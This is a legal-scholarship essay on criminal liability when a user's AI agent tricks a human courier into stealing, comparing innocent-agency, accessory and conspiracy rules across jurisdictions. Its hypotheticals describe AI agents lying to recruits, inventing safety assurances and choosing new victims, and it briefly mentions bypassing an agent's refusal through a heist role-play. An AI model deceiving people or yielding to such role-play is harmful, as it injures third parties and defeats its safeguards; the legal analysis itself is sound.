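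The court can still convict the user of obtaining by deception if it treats the order as his own conduct, carried out with a tool. In most of version A it hardly matters whether a court calls the AI agent a tool, but it matters here because a court that refused to do so could not attribute the deception to anyone. The prosecutor would do better to charge theft, for which the courier's act is enough.

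### Wordings that leave room for an AI agent

None of the four versions restricts how the user must bring about the act. He can cause a courier to collect something by letter, by telephone, through a friend or through software. An AI agent between the user and the courier is therefore less of an obstacle than it might seem. The wordings differ more in what they require at the end of the chain:

| Version | Who must perform the act | Must that person be innocent? | Must the user intend that a person will act? |
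|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11.3 (Australia) | Another person | No | Probably |
| Section 2(b) (US federal law) | Not specified | No | No |
| Model Penal Code | Another person | Yes | Not expressly |
| English draft clause | Another person | Yes | Yes |

Section 2(b) is the broadest of the four rules because it requires only "an act", and its notes expressly include an instrumentality as well as an agent. The other three require a person, and the courier meets that requirement. A prosecutor should therefore build the case on the courier's conduct and treat the AI agent as the user's means of procuring it. In Australia, an argument that the AI agent was itself the user's innocent agent would fail, because software is not "another person".

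The *Model Penal Code* defines a person as including any natural person and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. It does not mention machines, which there was little reason to consider in 1962. Its phrase "irresponsible person" may therefore not cover AI agents, even if it might seem to describe some of them well.

### What the user has to know

The user does not need to know who the courier is. The English draft clause requires D to intend that "a person (whether or not P)" commit the conduct element. In the Law Commission's example, a man writes to his nine-year-old nephew, telling him to burn down the local cricket club's pavilion in return for presents. The nephew shows the letter to his eight-year-old brother, who sets the fire. The uncle is as culpable as if his nephew had done it, because he wanted the pavilion burnt.

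The uncle wrote to somebody, but in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Stonehouse* (1978) the intermediary received no instructions. Stonehouse faked his death, intending his wife to claim on his life insurance. She knew nothing of the plan, and he never asked her to claim because he could expect a widow to do that without prompting. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain property by deception. Alldridge thinks "innocent agent" is only a convenient label for the wife, since her claim would have been a foreseeable result of what Stonehouse did. On either view, a defendant can use someone without communicating with her, which helps the prosecution of a user whose AI agent sent all the messages.

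The user also doesn't need to know how the AI agent will carry out the theft. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a man promises a nine-year-old boy a present if he steals a video recorder from his grandmother. The boy can't find one and takes a digital radio instead. The man is still guilty of theft, because he intended the boy to take his grandmother's property and the boy did. The courier's route, his fee and the story he heard matter even less than which item was taken, because they are only steps towards the taking that the user must intend.

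He may, however, need to expect that some person will take the equipment. Suppose the user believed that the storeroom was fully automated and that his AI agent would direct a robot to bring the equipment out. He wanted a theft, but the English draft clause requires him to intend to cause a person to commit one. The Australian wording raises the same problem if procuring means intentionally causing another person's conduct. If the robot had fetched the equipment, the user would have committed theft himself by using a machine. It would be absurd for him to escape liability because the AI agent used a person instead to save money.

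The draft clause does not bind English judges, who could avoid this result by asking only whether he intended the taking. The wording of section 2(b) avoids it. In practice, few defendants could claim to have believed that a robot would take the equipment, since most people know that equipment does not leave a storeroom without a person carrying it.

### When the courier may not be innocent

A prosecutor may be sure of the user's guilt but unsure of the courier's. Perhaps the courier accepted 400 pounds to make the collection at two in the morning, and jurors can't agree whether he guessed the truth. If the case against the user depended on the courier's innocence, the user's lawyer could exploit this doubt by arguing that the courier was a thief, even though that would hardly make the user seem less blameworthy.

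The Australian rule removes this opportunity, because the prosecution does not have to prove that the courier was innocent. The Attorney-General's Department explains that section 11.3 extends the law on accessories. An accessory can be guilty even if nobody has prosecuted the principal offender, but the prosecution must still prove that the principal committed the offence. Section 11.3 drops that requirement. The old heading, "Innocent agency", was therefore misleading, and "Commission by proxy" is better.

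It is less clear when someone "procures" a knowing thief. A courier who knowingly takes the job for money has made his own choice, so arguably the user persuaded him rather than caused him to act. The Department says that the distinctions between procuring, abetting, counselling and aiding remain "obscure" in the Australian cases. But if the courier was guilty, the user can be guilty as an accessory, and the Code allows a court to convict a person who must be either a perpetrator or an accessory without deciding which.

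English law has a similar solution. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the prosecution said that a man had either killed his wife or had somebody else kill her. The Court of Appeal held that the jury could convict him even if some jurors thought he was the principal offender and others thought he was an accessory. In the storeroom case, the jurors could all find the user guilty, even if those who believed the courier saw the user as the perpetrator and the others saw him as an accessory to the courier's theft.

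The versions also differ if the AI agent threatens the courier instead of deceiving him. In Australia, the Attorney-General's Department would apply the rule in the same way. The Law Commission would not, because a person who steals under threat knows exactly what he is doing. It would convict the person behind the threat as an accessory, even if the courier had a complete defence of duress. (That defence requires a threat of death or serious injury. If the AI agent threatened only to publish the courier's private photographs, he would have no defence in England and would be guilty of theft himself.)

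### Accessory and conspiracy charges

Krook says that a user who deliberately directs an AI agent to commit a crime is liable "as an accessory before the fact or for conspiracy", even if the user performs none of the final acts. Krook is right that such a user is guilty, but neither label fits version A very well.

Krook's main example is a bank robbery. The AI agent hires people to rent a van, drive it and teach the user to shoot and pick locks, and then the user robs the bank. Attributing the robbery to the user requires no special rule, because he committed it himself. If he had stayed at home while the hired people knowingly robbed the bank, he would be an accessory to their crime, as Krook says.

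In version A, there is no such crime to be an accessory to. The courier did not commit theft because he was honest, and the AI agent did not because it cannot commit offences. Under Australia's Code, the offence "must have been committed by the other person". A court can convict an accessory when the other person has escaped prosecution, but that provision covers a thief who has fled abroad or died, not a courier who committed no theft.

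English law has an exception. When someone uses lies or threats to bring about the conduct element of an offence, courts have sometimes convicted that person as an accessory for "procuring" it, even though there was no guilty principal. In *R v Millward* (1994), for example, an employer told a worker to drive a tractor and trailer with a badly maintained hitch. The trailer came loose and killed someone in a passing car. The jury acquitted the driver of causing death by reckless driving, but the Court of Appeal upheld the employer's conviction for procuring that offence.

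An English prosecutor could therefore call the user in version A an accessory, but only by relying on what the Law Commission calls an anomaly. The Commission says courts usually convict in such cases under the innocent-agent rule instead. Krook comes close to this answer when he discusses recruits, concluding that someone who coordinates a crime may be responsible as a principal even if the person who carries it out knows nothing about it. That conclusion describes the criminal user better than his account of that user's liability does.

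Conspiracy fails for a different reason. It requires an agreement between at least two parties to commit an offence. The user made no agreement with another person when he instructed the AI agent, because software is not a person. The courier agreed only to collect a client's property for 25 pounds. Under the Australian Code, at least one party besides the defendant must have intended that somebody would commit the offence.

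Under the Code, a person can be guilty of conspiracy even if his only partner was a company or someone not criminally responsible. But Parliament had to provide for both situations, and it has not done so for software. American law varies. The Model Penal Code looks mainly at whether the defendant himself agreed, so a partner who was only pretending to agree would be enough, but that partner must still be a person.

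When Krook discusses groups, he recognises that at least two users must agree. If the user in version A had planned the theft with his flatmate, they would both be guilty of conspiracy in England as soon as they agreed, even if neither ever opened the AI agent. In Australia, one of them would also have to do something to carry out the plan, and typing the prompt would surely be enough.

Once the innocent-agent rule makes the user the perpetrator of a theft, other people can be accessories to it. Suppose a colleague who knows his plan lends him a company login so that the AI agent can pay couriers. She can be guilty because she knowingly helped him commit theft, even though the courier is not guilty. She need not have agreed to take part or caused the courier to do anything.

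Section 44 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* also makes it a separate offence to do an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, intending to encourage or assist it. This may be useful as an alternative charge, but a conviction for encouraging theft is not a conviction for theft. The Law Commission made the same point about the older offence of incitement when it discussed the man who lied about V's consent. If the user got the equipment he wanted by having someone take it, the court should be able to convict him of theft.

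### Dividing the job among several recruits

The AI agent could also have hired four people. One photographs the storeroom door, another rents a van, the courier loads the equipment, and a fourth repacks it and posts it to the user. Each believes that the user owns the equipment. Dividing the work this way may keep all four innocent.

It doesn't help the user, because the court compares the conduct with his knowledge, and he knew what the errands were for. The prosecution needs only the courier's errand to prove the conduct element of theft. The photograph and the van are preparation, and the prosecution can use them as evidence of the plan without attributing them to anyone.

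If an offence requires acts by two recruits, the court would have to attribute both acts to the user. For example, one recruit might telephone the attendant and read out an order without knowing it is false, while another collects the goods. Section 11.3 refers to "another person", but in Australian statutes the singular normally includes the plural. It would be strange if a user could escape liability by hiring two people where one would have been enough.

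Krook argues that intent becomes much harder to find when AI agents create further AI agents, because the user's instructions become more remote. That is true of a user who started with a lawful request. But a user who asked for a theft intended it from the start, even if his request passed through five programs before it reached a human. The prosecution still has to prove that his request led to the theft, and it has more steps to prove when more programs were involved.

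The division of the work is also weak evidence against the user. If a human organiser gives each helper a small task and tells them nothing about the others, we suspect that he is hiding something. But AI agents often divide ordinary jobs into small tasks because it is efficient. Unless the user asked the agent to keep the recruits apart, the division doesn't show what he wanted.

The position is different if several users each contributed a part. An employee who asked the company's AI agent for the storeroom's address because he thought a customer needed it did not intend the theft. If his manager then used the address to have the equipment stolen, the manager is the perpetrator and the employee, like the courier, is innocent.

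### A user nobody can identify

Krook treats the unknown user as a separate scenario. The user may have hidden behind a shell company or a VPN, which conceals where internet traffic comes from, or run a freely available model that needs no account. In his table of outcomes, Krook lists this user as not liable because nobody knows who the user is or what they intended.

But a person can be guilty without anyone knowing who he is. A man who kills someone with a letter bomb is a murderer even if the police never find him, and their failure to find him doesn't reveal a gap in the law of murder. An anonymous user who wanted the equipment stolen is a thief for the same reasons as a named one. In version C, there would be no thief even if the police knew everything about the user. It is therefore a mistake to treat the two cases as the same kind of responsibility gap, since more evidence would identify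 the anonymous thief but would not make the user in version C guilty.

The prosecution has to prove both who gave the instruction and what that person intended. In a theft, identifying the person may be easier because the stolen equipment has to be delivered somewhere. A user can disguise his internet connection more easily than the place where he receives a heavy parcel. If the AI agent hires someone to destroy something rather than deliver it, the police have no delivery address and may have only the payment to trace.

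If two flatmates share a login, proof that the instruction came from their account doesn't show which of them typed it. An English court can convict both if they acted together. In *R v Swindall and Osborne* (1846), two men raced their carts along a road and one of them ran over and killed a pedestrian. The prosecution could not show whose cart it was, but each man was guilty either of killing the pedestrian or of encouraging the other. If only one flatmate was involved and the prosecution can't prove which, the jury must acquit both.

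Prosecutors are used to proving what a person wanted. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for American lawyers, notes that they can establish a state of mind through direct or circumstantial evidence, and in some cases through wilful blindness. The user's prompt is the obvious place to start, but "I don't care how" is ambiguous, because a man who wants a lawful purchase and doesn't mind which shop it comes from might write the same thing.

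The surrounding facts can make the prompt much clearer. If the owner had refused to sell the user the equipment a week earlier, the user knew it was not for sale. His budget may be even stronger evidence. If he let the AI agent spend at most 50 pounds on equipment worth 4,000, the agent could pay a courier but not come close to paying the owner.

Attempts to get round the AI agent's safeguards could be even stronger evidence of intent. Suppose the agent refused because the equipment belonged to somebody else, and the user then got it to agree by telling it to play a character in a heist film. He could no longer claim that he had never thought about who owned the equipment. A vague warning would be weaker evidence, because AI systems sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a person who rewords one may only be impatient.

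His conduct afterwards is also relevant. A user who files off the serial number and sells the equipment the same evening behaves like a thief, while one who asks for a receipt and registers the warranty in his own name probably believes that he bought it. His use of a VPN suggests that he wanted privacy, but it proves much less about his intent, because many honest people use one.

Krook thinks the recruit might hold useful evidence if the AI agent told him what its user had instructed and said it had decided to ask for something else. Investigators should keep such a message, but relying on it would be risky. The agent may have misdescribed its instructions, or a careful criminal could have told it to send that message. The message would become valuable if its account of the instructions matched the original prompt.

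That requires someone to still have the prompt. Krook cites the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI as a precedent for ordering the preservation of chat logs, but that was a civil copyright case, and the order required OpenAI to keep records it already held. If the user ran the model on his own computer, there may be no company that a court could order to keep the logs, and he can delete them himself.

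The innocent-agent rule can also help when the user lives abroad, because it attributes to him an act that took place where the recruit was. Under the Australian Code, the courts generally have jurisdiction if at least part of the conduct making up the offence occurs in Australia. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a drug importer who uses an unwitting carrier, and says that the offence is complete when the carrier enters the country with the drugs. On the same reasoning, someone abroad who uses an unwitting recruit to take equipment from a storeroom in Sydney commits the theft in Sydney. The police would still have to find him and persuade the country where he lives to hand him over.

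## Where the rule stops: personal offences, changed plans, withdrawal and refusal

The user in version A, who wanted the equipment stolen, is guilty partly because of facts that another case might lack. Anyone can commit theft, the courier was unaware of any wrongdoing, and the AI agent obtained what the user had asked for. The user also never changed his mind, and the courier accepted the job.

### Offences that only some people can commit

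The leading English case on who can commit an offence through someone else is *Regina v Cogan and Another*, usually cited as *Cogan and Leak* (1976). Leak brought Cogan home and got him to have sex with Leak's wife. She did not consent, and Leak knew it, but Cogan said he had believed that she did. A jury convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it. On appeal, the court upheld Leak's conviction but quashed Cogan's, because the House of Lords had decided a few weeks earlier that a genuine belief in consent was a defence, even if unreasonable. Since 2003, English law has required the belief to be reasonable.

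Krook uses the case to show that a mistaken belief can protect a recruit, but gets two facts wrong. Cogan was charged and convicted, and cleared only on appeal, whereas Krook says he was not charged. Leak was convicted as an accessory, whereas Krook says the court found him guilty as the principal. The judges did add that the prosecution could have charged Leak as a principal.

That remark has caused most of the controversy. At the time, a husband could not in law rape his wife by his own act while they lived together. The judges reasoned that the law presumed that she consented to sex with her husband, but not with a friend he had procured. Alldridge objects that the charge would have had to say that Leak had intercourse with his wife without her consent. He had not done so, and it would not have been a crime at the time if he had. The House of Lords abolished the husband's immunity in 1991,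 but the same difficulty arises with any offence that only certain people can commit.

Under the Australian Code, a court asks whether the conduct would have been an offence if the procurer had engaged in it himself. For Leak, the answer in 1975 would have been no, so the Attorney-General's Department says the Code implicitly rejects the English decision. The Department considers offences that only federal public officials can commit more important in practice. If an outsider threatens an official into abusing her office, a court can attribute her conduct to him, and he may have the necessary dishonest intention, but he can't be guilty of that offence as the perpetrator because he is not an official.

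An AI agent could create the same problem by deception. Suppose a user wants to see a competitor's confidential bid for a government contract. His AI agent writes to an official, poses as her department's legal team and tells her that the rules require her to release the bid. She believes the message and sends the bid. The user can't be guilty of abusing public office through her, and he can't be her accessory because she has committed no offence. The prosecutor would need an offence that anyone can commit, such as fraud.

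The Law Commission wanted to remove this limit in England. Under its unenacted draft clause, a person could commit an offence through an innocent agent even if he did not fit the offence's description of who can commit it. A woman could then be guilty of rape as a principal, for instance, if she used a deceived man to commit it. Legislators can also avoid the problem through the way they define an offence. The Australian guide notes that if rape means *causing* sexual penetration without consent, a court doesn't need the innocent-agent rule to convict someone like Leak.

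Some offences can be committed by anyone, but arguably only in person. Burglary, for example, requires the burglar to enter a building. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), the court held that a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered it. Alldridge argues from this that a person does not enter a building by sending a child, a monkey or a robot into it. If he is right, the user in version A stole the equipment but did not burgle the storeroom. He acknowledges that the two leading textbooks on theft disagreed, and the Law Commission plainly thought that someone who sent a dupe into a house should be guilty of burglary. The answer could affect the sentence, since the maximum is ten years for burglary of a building that is not a home and seven for theft.

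Driving offences are similar. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor gave his driver negligent directions, and the driver followed them while taking proper care. The conductor was not guilty of aiding and abetting careless driving, because the driver had not driven carelessly. The conductor could not be the perpetrator either, because he had not been driving.

Suppose the courier is reversing his van away from the storeroom. The AI agent is watching through a camera that the user carelessly pointed the wrong way. It tells him the road is clear, and he hits a parked car. If the courier was right to rely on the message, nobody drove carelessly. Alldridge thinks that if negligence by people who aren't driving became a serious problem, Parliament might have to create an offence to cover it. Remote guidance by software may make his suggestion more relevant than it was in 1990.

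### A recruit who knows only part of the truth

Suppose a user wants a competitor's storeroom burnt down. His AI agent pays a man to break a padlock at night and leave a box inside. The AI tells him the box contains a hidden camera, but it contains a device that starts a fire. The man knows he is trespassing and damaging a padlock, but he doesn't know about the fire. He is a partly innocent agent, and the difficulty is whether the user can be guilty of a more serious offence than the man is.

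For a time, English law did not allow a person who arranged an attack to be convicted of a more serious offence than the people who carried it out. In *R v Richards* (1974), a woman had hired two men to beat up her husband, and they hurt him less than she had intended. The jury convicted the men of unlawful wounding and the woman of the more serious offence of wounding with intent to cause grievous bodily harm. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to match theirs.

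The House of Lords disapproved of *Richards* in *R v Howe* (1987). Although the Lords did not need to decide the point, the Law Commission treats it as settled. In its example, D gives P a gun and urges him to fire it at V to scare them. D says the gun is loaded with blanks but knows the bullets are live. P knows that V has a serious heart condition, so even firing blanks would be dangerous. If P shoots and kills V, P is guilty of manslaughter and D of murder.

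The user who wanted the storeroom burnt is therefore guilty of arson, while the recruit is guilty only of damaging the padlock. (Trespass is usually only a civil wrong in England, though it is a crime in many US states.) The Law Commission would explain this result by treating the recruit as an innocent agent for the arson, because he lacked the fault that arson requires, even though he is guilty of damaging the padlock.

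Alldridge objects to the innocent-agent rule in these cases too, and says it is untrue that Mrs Richards procured an aggravated wounding. His objection seems stronger in her case than in the arson case, because her husband never suffered the harm she wanted, whereas the storeroom burned down as the user intended.

German law would also make the user the perpetrator of the arson. The recruit did not intend a fire, and the user exploited his mistake, which is ordinary indirect perpetration. The phrase "perpetrator behind the perpetrator" (*Täter hinter dem Täter*) is for harder cases, where the person who performs the act is fully guilty of the same offence. Courts normally treat the person behind him as an instigator, but they have made exceptions.

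In the Cat King case of 1988, two people persuaded a gullible police officer that a demon would kill millions of people unless he sacrificed a particular woman. He stabbed her, but she survived. He was guilty of attempted murder because he could have realised that the killing was not justified. The Federal Court of Justice nevertheless held that the two people who deceived him were perpetrators too, since they had used his delusion to control him. The same reasoning could apply to a user who had an AI agent create a similar delusion in a recruit. It would be harder to apply if the agent had invented the delusion without the user's knowledge.

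In 1994 the same court convicted leading East German officials as perpetrators of killings by border guards who were themselves guilty. The officials controlled an organisation in which whichever guard was on duty would almost automatically carry out orders. An AI agent with access to a marketplace can also replace one recruit with another, but the comparison is weak because a freelancer can ignore a message offering him 25 pounds more easily than a border guard could ignore an order. German law also punishes an instigator in the same way as a perpetrator, so the choice between those labels matters less when the recruit is guilty than when he is innocent.

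### When the AI agent departs from the plan

The mother in *Michael* was guilty even though someone she had never asked gave the baby the poison, because she got the result she wanted. An AI agent may depart much further from a user's plan, by stealing from someone other than the intended victim or committing an additional crime.

Foster, an eighteenth-century judge, proposed a test that the UK Supreme Court quotes in *Jogee*. The instigator is also guilty if the person who commits the crime "in substance complieth" with the instigator's wishes and varies only the time, place or manner. If that person knowingly commits a different kind of crime, he alone is responsible. Foster was writing about guilty humans, but his distinction is also useful for AI agents.

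By that test, it makes no difference if the AI agent hires a different courier from the one the user suggested, or sends the courier through the back door, but it does matter if the agent adds a different crime. In the Law Commission's example, a man promises a boy a present for stealing from his grandmother. The man would not be guilty of arson if the boy set fire to her house in annoyance. Likewise, if the AI agent tricked a second recruit into starting a fire to distract the guards, a user who wanted only the equipment would be guilty of stealing it but would not have intended the arson.

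A change of victim is more difficult. If a hired arsonist burns the wrong house by mistake, the hirer is guilty. Under some authority, the hirer is not guilty if the arsonist deliberately burns a different house, but the Law Commission finds the limits of this exception unclear. It asks whether someone who encourages the theft of a Rolls-Royce should escape liability because the thief takes the same owner's Bentley instead.

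Suppose the user wanted equipment belonging to a competitor, and the AI agent had the courier take an identical machine from a charity next door. If the agent misread the address, this is like the arsonist's mistake. If its log shows that it chose the charity because the competitor's door was locked, the change looks deliberate, but no human decided to make it. Clearing the user because his software chose another victim would be as odd as treating the software as an independent cause. His liability should instead depend on what his instructions left open. "Get me one, I don't care how" covers the charity's machine. If he told the agent to take only the competitor's machine, he has a much better argument that he did not intend this theft.

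Krook would instead ask whether the user foresaw the larger crime as a possible outcome of a "joint enterprise". He relies on *Chan Wing-siu* (1985), a decision of the Privy Council, the London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Under its rule, when two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed another, the other person was also guilty of the second crime if he had foreseen that it might happen and carried on, even if he did not intend it.

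The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Jogee* in 2016. Jogee had shouted encouragement from outside a house while his friend stabbed a man to death inside. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jogee of murder if he had realised that his friend might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court held that this direction was wrong, and a new jury convicted him of manslaughter at a retrial.

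Besides knowing the essential facts, an accessory must now intend to assist or encourage the crime. If the crime requires a particular intention, he must also intend to help the principal act with that intention. For murder, the accessory must at least intend to assist in the intentional infliction of grievous bodily harm (Monaghan, 2022, *Criminal Law Directions*). Foresight is only evidence from which a jury could infer the necessary intention, according to a handout from the Criminal Bar Association.

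The intention can be conditional. In *R v Collison* (1831), two men went out at night to steal apples, and one attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury to convict the other man of the attack only if both men had meant to use extreme violence against anyone who tried to catch them. Suppose an AI agent hires a knowing thief to steal from the storeroom, and the thief breaks a guard's skull. The user is an accessory to the theft, but he is an accessory to causing the injury with intent only if he intended the thief to do serious harm if necessary. Knowing that there was a guard would not be enough, but a jury might infer that intention if he had typed "deal with the guard however you have to".

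The Law Commission had defended the *Chan Wing-siu* rule in 2007 by arguing that criminal ventures tend to escalate. It cited research in which arrested gang members were five times as likely as other arrestees to report owning a gun, and studies of how people in groups take more risks and feel less responsible. This evidence concerns people who influence one another. A user acting alone with an AI agent feels no pressure from a gang, although the agent may escalate for other reasons. The argument still has supporters, and Australia's highest court declined to follow *Jogee* later in 2016.

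Even the old rule would not have applied as Krook suggests, because it required a partner who committed the further crime, and an AI agent can't commit a crime. If the recruit is guilty, the user may be an accessory to the recruit's crime, and *Jogee* applies. If the recruit is innocent, there is no principal offender, and the prosecution must prove that the user himself had the necessary fault.

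### Cancelling the task

Suppose that the user in version A regrets the plan and cancels the task when the courier is already driving to the storeroom.

In the closest case, *White v Ridley* (1978), a man sent drugs to Australia with an airline that did not know what it was carrying. He tried to stop the shipment before it arrived, but failed. Australia's highest court upheld his conviction for importing the drugs. Justice Gibbs said that a person who wants to withdraw must do so in time and take whatever action he reasonably can to undo the effect of what he has done.

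In older cases, too, regret alone is not enough. In an example from *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, the poisoned-apple case, a man orders a killing and then changes his mind. He is not an accessory if he tells the killer to stop before the killing, but if he keeps his change of mind to himself, he is still liable "notwithstanding my private repentance". A person who withdraws later must do more. In *Regina v Becerra and Cooper* (1975), Becerra had given his companion a knife to use if anyone disturbed their burglary. When someone did, Becerra said "Come on, let's go" and left through a window. His companion committed murder, and the court held that Becerra would have needed to do something "vastly more effective" to withdraw.

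Those two cases concern people who had encouraged or helped a guilty human. Their change of mind could matter because they might still influence the killer's decision. An honest courier has no criminal decision to reconsider, so the user is more like someone who has posted a letter bomb. If he regrets it the next day, he has to stop the delivery, and he is guilty of murder if the bomb kills someone.

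Pressing "cancel" may therefore not be enough. If the command stops the AI agent but sends nothing to the courier, he will carry on to the storeroom, and the user may have disabled the system best able to call him back. A cancellation that automatically tells the courier not to collect the equipment is much better, provided he reads it in time. The user should check whether the courier has been told, because he may still be on his way even if the task list is empty.

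If the AI agent can't reach the courier, the user can still contact the marketplace, ring the storeroom or call the police. An honest courier may be easier to stop than an accomplice, because he has no wish to steal and would probably turn round if he learnt the truth. A user who tried all three and failed would have a reasonable argument under Justice Gibbs's test, but cancelling the task and doing nothing more would not be enough.

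A user who withdraws in time prevents the theft but may still be guilty of attempting it. English law has no general defence for someone who abandons an attempt after going far enough to commit one. The *Model Penal Code* gives a defence to a person who prevents the crime, if his change of heart is complete and voluntary. Under either system, the user himself must withdraw. He has not done so if the AI agent calls off the courier because the price of the equipment has fallen.

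### When the recruit refuses or goes to the police

A courier who becomes suspicious might report the job instead of just refusing it. If the police ask him to go ahead while they watch, it is doubtful whether his act still counts as the user's.

In a similar case before the High Court of Australia, *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), Pinkstone sent a box by air from Sydney to Perth. It contained a safe holding 725 grams of methylamphetamine, which the airline knew nothing about. In Perth, police officers borrowed airline uniforms, and one of them handed the box to the man who came to collect it. The court attributed the airline's carriage of the drugs to Pinkstone. Two of the judges said it could not attribute the officer's act to him, because an officer trying to catch an offender is not the offender's instrument. Pinkstone was still guilty of supplying the drugs, because the local definition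 of "supply" included sending them, and the sending was complete before the officer handed them over.

The same two judges cite *R v Johnson* (1841), in which a man suggested to a servant that they rob his employer's house. The servant pretended to agree, told the police and opened the doors on their instructions. Because the servant had opened the house lawfully, the man who walked in was not guilty of burglary. In the storeroom case, then, the outcome could depend on when the courier went to the police. If he collected the equipment only to help them catch the user, a court should not attribute the taking to the user, who might be guilty only of an attempt. If he became suspicious after loading the van, the theft was already complete.

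If the courier refuses, nobody has taken anything. An attempt under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an intention to commit the offence and an act that goes beyond mere preparation. The user in version A had the intention, and after typing his request he had nothing left to do. His position resembles that of Stonehouse, who was guilty of an attempt before his wife had claimed the insurance money. But Stonehouse had already faked the death her claim would depend on. If the first courier declines, nobody has gone near the storeroom, and a court could well decide that looking for a courier was only preparation. An attempt would be much easier to prove if a courier had accepted the job and a receptionist had turned him away.

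The offence of encouraging or assisting crime, under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, fits the courier's refusal better because it does not require the crime to happen. An offer of £25 to collect the equipment is capable of encouraging the courier to take it, even if he says no.

An honest courier would not have been guilty of theft even if he had accepted, but under the Act it is enough that the user would have had the fault required for theft if he had taken the equipment himself. The Law Commission had recommended a similar rule. The Act also covers someone who arranges for another person to do the encouraging, but an AI agent is not a person, so the prosecutor should again treat the message to the courier as the user's own act.

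Section 45 covers someone who does not intend to encourage a crime but believes that it *will* happen and that his act will encourage or assist it. The user in version B only suspected that the AI agent might obtain the equipment in this way, which is not a belief that it would. The Law Commission accepted that, under its proposals, a person who believed only that someone might commit the offence would not be liable for encouraging or assisting it.

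If the courier in version C refused the job and showed the police the message, they would have nobody to charge with attempting or encouraging a theft, although the same message from a human sender would be strong evidence against that sender. The user wanted a lawful purchase and did not intend to steal, which rules out an attempt. He also neither intended nor expected anyone to take a stranger's property, which rules out the offences of encouraging or assisting. The same problem would arise with the software maintainer who refused the harmful code during the AI Security Institute's tests, if no human intended to corrupt his project.

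## When no human intended the crime: users, developers and companies

In version C of the storeroom case, the user wanted a lawful purchase, the courier believed the AI agent's false story, and a stranger lost equipment worth 4,000 pounds. The police have no one to charge with theft, but the owner can still sue, because English civil law makes a person who takes someone else's goods liable even if he acted honestly.

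The innocent-agent rule doesn't help them, because neither man was dishonest and the rule doesn't remove the need to prove dishonesty. If the user had collected the equipment from the storeroom himself, believing that his AI agent had bought it, he would not have been a thief either.

If the user notices the courier's charge of 25 pounds on his card statement, works out what happened and decides to keep the equipment, he probably becomes a thief at that point. The Theft Act 1968 protects an honest buyer who gave value for goods and later discovers that the seller had no right to sell them. But nobody sold this user anything, and he paid only for the courier.

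### A user who suspected

Version B is harder because people can suspect things in very different ways. Suppose the same AI agent got the user a ladder last month, and a neighbour later came round to ask for it back. The user now thinks the agent might do the same thing again, but he sends the request for the equipment anyway because he needs it by Friday.

In Australia, the prosecution must prove that the user procured the courier's conduct, which the Attorney-General's Department takes to mean intentionally bringing it about. If he expected the AI agent to order the machine from a shop, he did not intend any courier to collect it from the storeroom, and so did not procure the collection, even if he saw theft as a risk.

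His defence is weaker if he knew that a courier would fetch the machine from that storeroom and was unsure only whose it was. He then intended the courier's trip, and the machine's ownership is a circumstance, for which recklessness is generally enough under the Australian Code. He would have to argue instead that he was not dishonest, or that he did not mean to deprive the owner permanently.

The Model Penal Code seems more flexible, because a reckless user can commit an offence of recklessness through an innocent courier. But this is of little use in version B unless the prosecutor charges something other than theft, which the Code defines as requiring a purpose to deprive the owner.

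German law might convict more readily, because its idea of intention is wider. A person acts intentionally if he thinks a result is possible and accepts it, even if he doesn't want it for its own sake (*bedingter Vorsatz*, or conditional intent). If he seriously trusts that all will be well, he is only careless. So a user who thought "if it's someone else's, too bad" could be guilty of theft through the courier, while one who thought "surely the agent will buy one this time" would not be. The distinction depends on a passing thought that the user is unlikely to have written down.

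A prosecutor might also argue that the user was wilfully blind, which may be easier to prove against a user than against a courier because the user can often check. Adili might not have found the drugs even if he had searched his suitcase, but the user could have opened the AI agent's log and read the message to the courier. If he switched off the agent's notifications after the trouble with the ladder, that might be the kind of deliberate step that the US Supreme Court required in *Global-Tech*. Failing to read a log because it is 300 pages long is not such a step.

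The choice of charge can matter more than any of this. Suppose the AI agent told the courier that the client had lost his key, so the courier broke the padlock. In England, a person commits criminal damage if he intentionally or recklessly damages another's property. If the user in version B realised that the AI agent might have someone break into a stranger's storeroom, and unreasonably took that risk, he could be guilty of damaging the 10-pound padlock even if the court acquitted him over the 4,000-pound machine.

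### If the errand kills someone

Suppose the equipment is a gas heater fixed to the storeroom wall. The AI agent assures the courier that the gas is off. It isn't, and when he disconnects the heater, the gas explodes and kills a receptionist.

The user may have committed a homicide even though he never wanted anyone to die. In England the charge would be gross negligence manslaughter, as for the handyman who blocked the vent. The prosecution must prove that the user owed the victim a duty of care, that his breach of it caused her death, that the risk of death was serious and obvious, and that his carelessness was very bad. The courier did not know that the pipe was live, so his act would not break the chain of causation. The court does not need to attribute that act to the user, because the offence consists in causing a death.

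The prosecution would find it hardest to prove that the risk was obvious, which under *R v Rose* depends on what the user knew at the time. A user who only asked for "a heater" had no reason to expect anyone to disconnect a gas pipe. But if he had sent the AI agent a photograph of the heater with its pipe visible, and told it to have the heater removed from the wall by that night for no more than 25 pounds, he would have known that someone would be doing rushed, low-paid work on a gas supply. The prosecution would not have to prove that he foresaw the lie.

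A similar user would also be liable under the Model Penal Code, though the rules differ slightly. The Code defines manslaughter as killing recklessly and has a lesser offence of negligent homicide. For either offence, the death must normally fall within the risk that the defendant was, or should have been, aware of. A different kind of accident is enough if it causes the same kind of harm and is not too remote. An explosion is well within the risk created by sending an unqualified man to remove a gas heater. If the courier had instead died in a lorry crash on the way there, his death would have been unrelated to the user's disregard for gas safety.

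German law is simpler here because it distinguishes perpetrators from accessories only for intentional offences. For an offence of negligence, anyone whose breach of a duty of care causes a foreseeable and avoidable result is a perpetrator. Under section 222 of the German Criminal Code, which punishes negligent killing with up to five years in prison, the court would not have to decide whether the AI agent was a tool or whether the user controlled the courier's will. It could also convict several people separately. The user might be guilty because he ignored the pipe, the courier because he smelled gas and carried on, and a developer because it released an AI agent despite knowing that the agent made up safety assurances.

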